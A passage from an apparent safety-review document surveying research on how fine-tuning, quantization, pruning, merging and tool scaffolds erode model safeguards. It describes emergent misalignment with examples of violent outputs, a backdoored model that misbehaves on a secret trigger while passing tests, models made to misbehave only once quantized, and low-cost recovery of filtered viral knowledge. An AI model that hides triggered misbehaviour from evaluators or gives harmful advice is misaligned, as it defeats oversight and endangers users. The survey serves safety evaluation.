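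### Misbehaviour on unrelated subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code and then asked it about subjects other than programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, a model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

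Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

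Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 240 unfinished sentences as prompts. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted the model as affected only if the first copy scored significantly worse than the second. One prompt was about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

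GPT-4o was affected again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), were affected in both of their training runs. Three more were affected in one of their two runs. Larger models tended to get worse by more (correlation 0.67), but this result is based on 13 models and depends mostly on the few above 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports results consistent with larger models being more affected. Training on insecure code made all four of its models less aligned, and the two with published sizes have 235 billion and 397 billion parameters.

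Small models can also become misaligned, depending on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned by their measure. They also cite experiments by Chua and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment but medical data produced it at a rate of about 42%. A reviewer who knew only the insecure-code result would have missed the risk from medical data.

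Some of the misbehaviour that Schreiber and Goldstein measured in the medical models may be trained rather than emergent, because their test included questions about human safety, which overlap with medicine. Domingues and colleagues count misbehaviour as emergent only if both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the subject of the training, and if the model has not merely become less competent, so bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't qualify. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 medical models got worse. The distinction matters less for a safety review, since dangerous medical advice raises *H* either way, but it affects whether testers need to look beyond medicine.

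A single score can also hide which kinds of misbehaviour have developed. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and 13 training sets on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour differed greatly in which behaviours they showed. For 12 of the 13 training sets, the researchers also trained comparison models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These models showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the harmful answers were responsible, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. However, the study used only one training run for each combination, and Schreiber and Goldstein showed that a second run can give different results.

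### Can careful training prevent it?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is avoidable because it tends to appear late in training. They saved copies of each model during a run of about 40 steps and looked for the last copy that was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, that copy had learned at least 90% of the task. Outsiders can't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

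Early stopping worked less well with the medical data, where misalignment appeared early and stopping in time always lost more than 10% of the task performance. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained model when the researchers used hostile prompts, so the tendency may have been present before the ordinary test detected it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one training set and found no strong run with better behaviour at the same or lower training loss. This finding and the early-stopping results could both be correct, because a model can perform a task well before its training loss stops falling. Early stopping would then work by giving up the last part of the fit to the training data.

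Another defence, inoculation prompting, changes the training data to make the model less likely to generalise the bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a related study of three defences that developers use. The defences reduced misbehaviour overall but left some that appeared only in certain contexts, including after harmless prompts. A model can therefore pass a standard test and still misbehave when a conversation resembles its training data in some way.

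Researchers disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues describe three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona already in the model, the model infers an intent from the training data, or the training process favours broad solutions. The evidence for each comes from different models and training sets, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. Until someone does, a reviewer has little basis for predicting which harmless-looking data will cause trouble. Known triggers include training in which a model learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and datasets of unusual aesthetic preferences.

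### Restoring knowledge that developers left out

Filtering the original training data is meant to avoid the weakness of refusals, because an attacker can't release a dangerous ability that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without documents that appeared to concern dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

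The researchers measured the effect with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. A model can beat chance on the standard version of this test without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance in that format. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

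The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the missing subjects in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. Training on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to undo this safeguard by accident.

The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these long attacks would cost about $50 in computing time. The estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable training set and the skill to use it, which may be the harder part. Because the computing cost per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack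 on a model 100 times larger would cost around $5,000, or more if larger models also need more tokens. That is still far less than the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker targeting gpt-oss.

Filtering also fails if the prompt contains the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence or combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning followed by supplying the passage. A review that tested each change separately would miss this result.

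### Models of genes and proteins

Some scientific models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers often release the weights and, as the main safeguard, leave data on certain viruses out of training. Two groups have tested how well this safeguard holds in Evo 2, a model of genomes.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of the kind its developers had excluded, and a comparison copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. The first copy became somewhat better at predicting sequences it hadn't seen, but its advantage over the comparison copy was not statistically significant. It also gained a modest ability to predict one worrying property of a virus that was absent from all its training, scoring 0.59 on a scale where guessing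 scores 0.5. Neither the original model nor the comparison copy did better than guessing. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so an attacker would gain nothing by modifying Evo 2 for that task. Black and colleagues caution that they didn't test the model's ability to write new sequences, and that one general model might help with many tasks for which no specialised tool exists.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery depended on how closely the missing material resembled the new training data. After less than one hour of training on a single high-end processor, the model predicted close relatives of the viruses in that data as well as it predicted harmless material. For more distant relatives, much longer training brought a partial improvement in one case and none in another. The correlation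 between the model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $115 at the rental price Maiwald and colleagues assume. The new score was close to that of a model trained without filtering, but it is still a weak correlation.

Wei and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the internal activity of the original Evo 2, without fine-tuning the model. The predictor performed about as well as a comparable model trained on unfiltered data. Some of the relevant information was therefore already in Evo 2, and testing only the model's normal output would have underestimated how much.

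Neither group had a version of Evo 2 trained on the complete data, so they couldn't measure exactly how much ability the filtering had removed or how much came back. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own protein models, with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering mainly damaged performance on viral proteins, and larger models lost more. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 14 × 10^18 to 24 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and cost $47 to $79. A model about a fifth of that size needed 4.1 × 10^18 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

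Recovery took more resources as the models grew, but part of the ability came back without any forbidden data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. Still, a legitimate laboratory could restore some of the missing ability without intending to.

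The dollar figures do not include the work of finding and preparing data, though most protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and studied a single model design. They also stress that their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, and that nobody has established how these scores relate to an ability to cause harm. A reviewer can use the study as good evidence that the safeguard is reversible, but not as an estimate of the resulting danger.

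### Searching and testing for attacks and accidents

Researchers use different terms for deliberate and accidental changes. Research on attacks uses "malicious", "harmful" or "adversarial" fine-tuning and "tampering", while research on accidents uses "benign fine-tuning", "safety degradation" or "alignment fragility". A search for attacks alone could miss the audio study, which found one of the largest losses. "Emergent misalignment" needs a separate search. Researchers also use both spellings, "fine-tuning" and "finetuning".

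Deliberate attacks and accidents also need different tests. To estimate the worst case for a deliberate attack, the evaluator tries several methods, trains for as long as the attacker's budget allows and keeps the most dangerous version. To estimate how often ordinary customers would cause harm by accident, the evaluator should use popular training sets and recommended settings, do several runs, include a matched harmless comparison and ask questions far from the subject of the training.

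An attacker may also try to hide the change from these tests. Qi and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave badly mainly when a prompt contained a secret phrase. When they tested it on harmful instructions without the phrase, 4.2% of its answers received the worst grade, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When they added the phrase, 63.3% did.

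## What has research shown about compressing and merging models?

Many people assume that compressing a model makes it safer by making it less capable. In *PV-Tuning* (2024), Malinovskii, Mazur and colleagues introduced a method for storing models in as little as one or two bits per parameter. They answered a conference checklist question about safeguards for releasing high-risk models by saying it didn't apply, partly because a quantized model is typically "less capable (and therefore less risky)".

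A compressed model's hazard depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, and compression can damage one much more than the other. In some experiments, compression brought back most of the text that developers had trained a model to forget. In others, it left refusals unchanged or made them more frequent. Storing parameters in 8 bits has rarely caused measurable harm, while 2-bit storage and heavy pruning often have. At 4 bits, a very common setting, the outcome depends on the model and even on the particular compressed copy.

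Compression can also lower the budget an attacker needs, as in the earlier phone owner example. Malinovskii and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes existing capabilities more accessible. When they wrote, the best open-weight model had 70 billion parameters and took up 130 gigabytes, while most consumer graphics cards had 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bits per parameter, that model needs about 17.5 gigabytes.

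### How quantization rounds parameters

A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values, and an 8-bit parameter 256. In the simplest method, software finds the largest absolute value in a group of parameters, uses it to set a step size Δ, and rounds every parameter *w* in the group to the nearest multiple of Δ. With *N* bits,

Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w* / Δ)

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest value is 200. (Real parameters are much smaller, but only the proportions matter.) The step is then 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 = 1.5625 at 8 bits. Suppose a developer trains the model to forget something, and the training moves one parameter from 30 to 33.

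| Precision | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 33 |
| 8 bits | 29.69 | 32.81 |
| 4 bits | 25 | 25 |

Rounding to 8 bits preserves the change, but rounding to 4 bits removes it. A small change can still have an effect at 4 bits if it crosses a rounding boundary. For example, a parameter that moved from 36 to 39 would round to 50 instead of 25. But if the parameters are evenly spread, a change of 3 crosses a boundary only 12% of the time (3/25), so 4-bit rounding removes most of the developer's adjustments.

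### Bringing back forgotten text

Training a finished model to forget particular material is called unlearning. Developers usually keep the learning rate low to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less in three standard unlearning tests, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of one 8-billion-parameter model. Such training changes the parameters only slightly, and rounding them can erase the changes.

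Zhang and colleagues tested how much unlearned material returns when a model is compressed. They applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then compressed the models. With the unlearning methods designed to protect other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted material at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. At 8 bits they behaved much as they did at full precision. AWQ and GPTQ, more advanced 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much as simple rounding did.

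These percentages seem to compare each model with the original at the same precision. With one method, the unlearned model scored 13.0 on reproducing the novels word for word, against 99.8 for the original, so it retained 13%. After 4-bit compression, the scores were 75.6 and 85.3, so it retained 89%. A comparison model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before compression and 13.6 after. Compression didn't restore any of the text because this model had never learned it, which is a further reason to prefer filtering the original training data over unlearning.

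In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured parameter changes directly and confirmed that typical unlearning updates are too small to survive 4-bit rounding. Their remedy forces the unlearned model's outputs to differ from the original's by at least half a rounding step. Zhang and colleagues instead made larger changes, but only in the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted material. With one unlearning method, this cut the compressed model's score for reproducing the novels word for word from 66.0 to 0. With another, it cut the uncompressed model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2, so the remedy can do more harm than good.

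Later methods seem to do better. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose effects largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit compression, though the models lost some usefulness at 4 bits. The tests included WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, so this result is more relevant to a safety review than results on news and novels. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adapts the unlearning and the rounding to each other, and also reports forgetting that holds up substantially better after compression. The 83% figure therefore describes certain methods from 2024. If a developer relies on unlearning, the reviewer should find out which method it used and whether anyone has tested that method after compression.

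### Does ordinary quantization weaken refusals?

Rounding could in principle erase any safeguard that consists of small adjustments made to the parameters late in training. The evidence that it does so is much more mixed for refusals than for unlearning.

In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models with 13 billion parameters each and tested them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, toxicity and ethics. The 4-bit versions were about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved the scores for ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, several aspects of trustworthiness deteriorated significantly but scores on an ordinary knowledge test did not, so a developer who checked only whether the model still worked would have missed the decline.

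Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a similarly reassuring conclusion with newer models. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit compression lowered the success rate of attacks or left it unchanged. Compression did the clearest harm to SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Compression and higher temperature mostly did not worsen each other's effects.

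Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses. Kadadekar looked for compressed copies that would pass a quality check but fail a safety check, and found nine whose text quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals fell by at least 10. The table groups the results by format, including GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers.

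| Format | Copies tested | Copies that kept their quality but lost refusals | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column comes from an AI judge and the third from a separate measure of refusals, which is why a 3-bit copy could qualify even though the judged change was at most 8.2 points. In the worst case, the GPTQ copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, refusals fell by 68 points on the separate measure while the quality score rose by 8.5. Every model had 7 billion parameters or fewer. No human checked the labels, although a second AI judge agreed with the first on 90% of them.

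Medical tests also show that a compressed model can keep its ability without keeping its safety. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that, among the 4-bit models tested, Qwen2.5-7B best kept its accuracy on one medical exam but had the largest drop in its rate of refusing harmful medical requests.

### Why the studies disagree

Prasad and Pal and Kadadekar both tested 4-bit AWQ, so the number of bits can't explain why their results differ. They used different models, and they may have asked different kinds of harmful questions. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) offers another explanation: each compressed copy has its own pattern of rounding errors, and that pattern affects refusals.

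Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two ways. In the first, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer to each harmful request and measured how often the model continued it. Qwen2.5-3B did so 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an AI judge. In the second, the models answered jailbreak prompts with no opening supplied. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of these at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

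Kaya then made altered copies of the first two models to find the cause. Some copies had the 4-bit rounding errors in shuffled positions, and others had random noise of the same size. On average, these copies behaved almost like the originals, with changes of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Copies with the errors subtracted from the original parameters instead of added (*W* − *E* rather than *W* + *E*) moved in the opposite direction from the real 4-bit models, although neither reversal was statistically significant by itself. The specific errors therefore seem to matter, not just their size.

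If this holds more widely, two 4-bit copies of one model can differ in how safe they are. Kaya found some direct evidence of this in Qwen2.5-3B, where an AWQ copy showed the same increase in harmful answers as the ordinary 4-bit copy, but a copy in a common 4-bit GGUF format did not. The evidence comes from two small models, and the size of the effect is uncertain. When Kaya personally labelled a sample of the Qwen2.5-3B answers, the estimated increase was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

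A check on text quality wouldn't have caught these changes. Kaya made a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with rounding errors half the usual size. It predicted ordinary text about as well as the original but complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. Kadadekar compared several measures of quality with several measures of safety and found that, for every pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Kadadekar also looked for signs of trouble in the models' internal activity, with little success.

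The reviewer should record the compression method, the software and, if possible, the exact file in the evidence table, because "4-bit" alone is too vague. Kaya also cites research in which people prepared models to behave well at full precision but badly once quantized, which is another reason to test the compressed version itself.

### Compressing a model's working memory

Software can also apply quantization while a model is running. As a model writes a reply, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations, this cache takes up a lot of memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, describe compressing it as a default in the software that companies use to run models. The parameter file doesn't show whether an operator compresses the cache, so a reviewer has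 to ask about the planned settings.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found no setting that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its predictions of ordinary text became only about 3% worse on a standard measure. A fuller version of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives the percentage of 320 harmful requests that each model refused. Results for four of the models show how much the setting at which refusals break down varies.

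| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 |

The study's preferred measure, the share of a model's original refusals that turned into answers, makes the milder settings look worse than this table does. For Mixtral at 4 bits that share is 15.8%, yet the model's overall refusal rate rose slightly because even more prompts changed in the other direction. Kaya observed the same thing when storing parameters in 8 bits. The AI judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. Small disturbances push borderline answers both ways, so a reviewer should check the change in the overall rate before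 concluding that a safeguard has weakened. At 2 bits the overall refusal rate collapsed in all four models, although a refusal count can't show whether the resulting answers were coherent enough to help anyone.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parameters, usually by setting them to zero. The simplest method removes the parameters closest to zero. If it had to remove half of the parameters 4, −0.5, 3 and 1, it would keep 4 and 3. A popular method called Wanda scores each parameter by multiplying its size, ignoring its sign, by the strength of the signal it receives when the model processes sample text. If the −0.5 receives a signal of 20 and the others a signal of 1, the scores are 4, 10, 3 and 1, so Wanda keeps 4 and −0.5.

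The choice of sample text can therefore affect safety. If the text contains no dangerous requests, a parameter that matters mainly for refusing them may score low, and Wanda may remove it. Refusals may be especially vulnerable if, as some researchers think, they depend on a small fraction of the parameters.

Hong and colleagues found pruning much more damaging than quantization. When they halved the size of their 13-billion-parameter models through quantization, nearly all the scores stayed within 3 points of the original. When they pruned half of the parameters, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 13 to 26 points, and one model's ethics score fell by 40. Another model's ethics score, however, rose under two of the three pruning methods.

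Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In a common version, the training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

average over *x* in *D* of *KL*(*p*_teacher(· | *x*) ‖ *p*_student(· | *x*))

where *D* is a set of prompts and *KL* measures how far the student's probabilities for the next word are from the teacher's. The student can lose a safeguard if *D* contains no harmful requests, because the teacher then never demonstrates a refusal. It can also pick up a fault. If the teacher tends to give reckless advice on the prompts in *D*, the formula rewards the student for doing the same, whether or not anyone wanted that. For a distilled model, the reviewer should therefore search for published problems with the teacher as well as the student.

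von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation on more than 40 datasets. Their results support part of the assumption that compression lowers capability, but different abilities suffered very differently. The table shows how much of its original performance Llama-3.1-8B kept.

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 99.9% | 81.2% |
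| Pruning half of the parameters (Wanda) | 83.7% | 40.2% |
| Distillation into a model half the size (Minitron-Depth) | 92.3% | 47.0% |

A pruned or distilled model may thus be much worse at working through a long problem but still remember most of the facts it learned. Whether *H* falls depends on which ability the harm requires. The loss of reasoning is also partly reversible, since choosing sample text suited to the task improved pruned models' reasoning by up to 50%. Across the three approaches, von Rad and colleagues found that good performance after compression did not indicate that safety, fairness or privacy had been preserved.

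### Merging

The simplest way to merge two models is to take a weighted average of their parameters,

θ_merged = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose safety training moved a particular parameter by 4 in model A, and model B never had that training. An equal merge (α = 0.5) keeps a change of only 2. Nobody can tell from this arithmetic how often the merged model will refuse, because half of an adjustment doesn't necessarily produce half of its effect. But somebody who only wanted to combine two useful skills could weaken a safeguard this way, and a merge could equally pass on some of A's safeguards to a model that lacked them.

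*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) provides some evidence that the way a model is modified affects its trustworthiness. It examines models modified to use shorter chains of reasoning, which makes them cheaper to run. Among the merged models with 8 billion parameters, safety varied substantially with the merging strategy. In one family of models, a version trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers stayed close to the original on all three measures of trustworthiness, so shortening the reasoning does not necessarily make a model less safe. A reviewer who finds a published result about a merged model should therefore record which models its makers started from and how they combined the parameters.

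## What has research shown about adding tools, retrieval and scaffolds?

Tools, retrieved documents and scaffolds can raise a model's test scores as much as training with ten or twenty times the computation would. Some work with an unmodified model, while others need a little fine-tuning so the model learns to use them. The gain depends heavily on the task. A calculator and a search engine may greatly improve a model's answers to factual questions without improving its translations. Most of the experiments measured ability and didn't check whether the model still refused harmful requests, so a reviewer needs separate evidence about safeguards.

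### One task, step by step

Biologists often need to know how many fragments an enzyme will leave when it cuts a piece of DNA. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, used a simple agent for practical questions of this sort when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. With a document search added, such an agent would work roughly like this:

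1. The software builds a prompt from the question, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a proposed action, in this case a search for the short sequence where the enzyme cuts.
3. The software compares the query with a store of documents, adds the closest passages to the record and sends the whole prompt back.
4. The model reads the passages and writes a short Python program to find that sequence in the DNA.
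5. The software runs the program in a sealed-off environment and adds the output to the record, even if it is only an error message.
6. The model corrects the program if necessary, reads the result and submits an answer.

The search supplies facts that the model may not have learned. Python counts the letters in a long string exactly, where a language model might miscount. The loop lets the model recover from a mistake that would have made an answer wrong if it had only one attempt.

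Refusal training based on chat may fail at several of these points. In the institutes' loop, every prompt repeats the task, so a model could still detect a harmful goal at step 4. But some scaffolds give sub-tasks to separate copies of the model, and a copy given only "find this sequence in that file" has no harmful goal to detect. Retrieved passages can also make the prompt look very different from the conversations used in safety training. The model's output is now often a command, which a filter built to detect dangerous prose may miss.

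Software can also run the whole loop again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 99%. Real gains can be far smaller. In a later pilot on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the model solved 35% of 40 hacking-competition challenges per attempt on average, but only 45% at least once in ten attempts. It therefore succeeded in about 78% of attempts on the 18 challenges it ever solved and in none on the other 22, so further attempts would probably have added little. Repetition also helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempt worked, which is easy for a hidden password but much harder for a laboratory protocol.

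### Compute-equivalent gain

A browser that adds 10 points on one test doesn't necessarily help as much as a scaffold that adds 10 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for comparing such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The fivefold figure that Williams and colleagues cited comes from this survey.

Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores *p*, and adding a tool lifts the score to *p*\*. Let *C*′ be the computation needed to train a model that scores *p*\* without the tool, assuming that both training runs are as efficient as possible. Then

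compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The resulting model, Toolformer, beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved results on these tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

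| Change | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | 0.1% of training |
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Translation | About 1 (no gain) | 0.1% of training |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Long answers to questions | About 13 | 0.01% of training |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | Predicting Wikipedia text | About 43 | Under 3.3% of training, and under 10% more to run |
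| Retrieval (RETRO) | Predicting text in two other collections | Almost none | Under 3.3% of training, and under 10% more to run |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Short programming problems | More than 10 | No training, but about 80 times as much to run |

Many techniques in the survey had a gain above 20. Toolformer's translation score didn't improve even though its tools included a translation system, so a reviewer can't assume that a tool helps with the task it was made for.

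An attacker pays for fine-tuning once, while a scaffold like LATS makes every answer more expensive. An 80-fold increase would be a serious problem for a company with millions of customers, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once could probably afford it.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, and they warn that the researchers who reported those results may have chosen tests that favored their methods. Some estimates also rest on very little data. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 and had probably taken ten times as much computation to train. LATS beat an earlier scaffold by 39 points, which at that rate, estimated from just these two models, gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. A high gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test, rather than that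 the tool helps a great deal.

The unit can't be used when a model without tools can't do the task at all. In one 2023 experiment, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot. Given a short instruction, such as to make ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write code for the robot. No amount of training on text would let a model move liquids by itself, so *C*′ doesn't exist, and a reviewer has to record the robot's added physical abilities separately.

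These figures are out of date because they come from models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, and the survey did not establish how the gains change as models grow. Developers have since built tool use into training. For example, all the models in the institutes' test of Sonnet had learned to propose actions during their original development. A current model without any tools is therefore an artificial baseline, and it is usually more useful to compare a basic set of tools with a better one.

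Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", like the safety margin in the EU Code, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level its developers consider dangerous. This recommendation doesn't depend on the survey's exact numbers.

### One model, two memory systems

A scaffold can make a very large difference without adding tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives scores for one model in two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

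In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
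|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses run at the same setting, the difference is 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. The Provider Adapter, which had the better memory, also cost less at maximum effort, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness. A tester who raised the reasoning effort in the Standard harness to measure Astra's full ability would have spent more and still greatly underestimated the model.

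OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was making a claim about its own product, but ARC Prize's results with Astra make it more credible.

Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness also changes. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but one of 55 points instead of 92. A reviewer who uses an older model's record to predict a new one's behaviour could make the same error without noticing, because many summaries give a score and leave out the harness.

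ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent solves puzzles and doesn't test how hazardous it is. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Better memory might help just as much in a long cyberattack, where an agent has to keep track of many machines and failed attempts, but these scores don't show that it would.

### Biology questions with and without tools

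The institutes' two pilots come closer to hazardous work, and NIST cites them as evidence that evaluators should give models the tools that human experts use. Only the American institute published biology results. It tested the same model with and without tools on two parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. One part has 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, and the other has 33 about planning multi-step cloning procedures. The tools let the model write and run Python with standard biology packages instead of answering directly.

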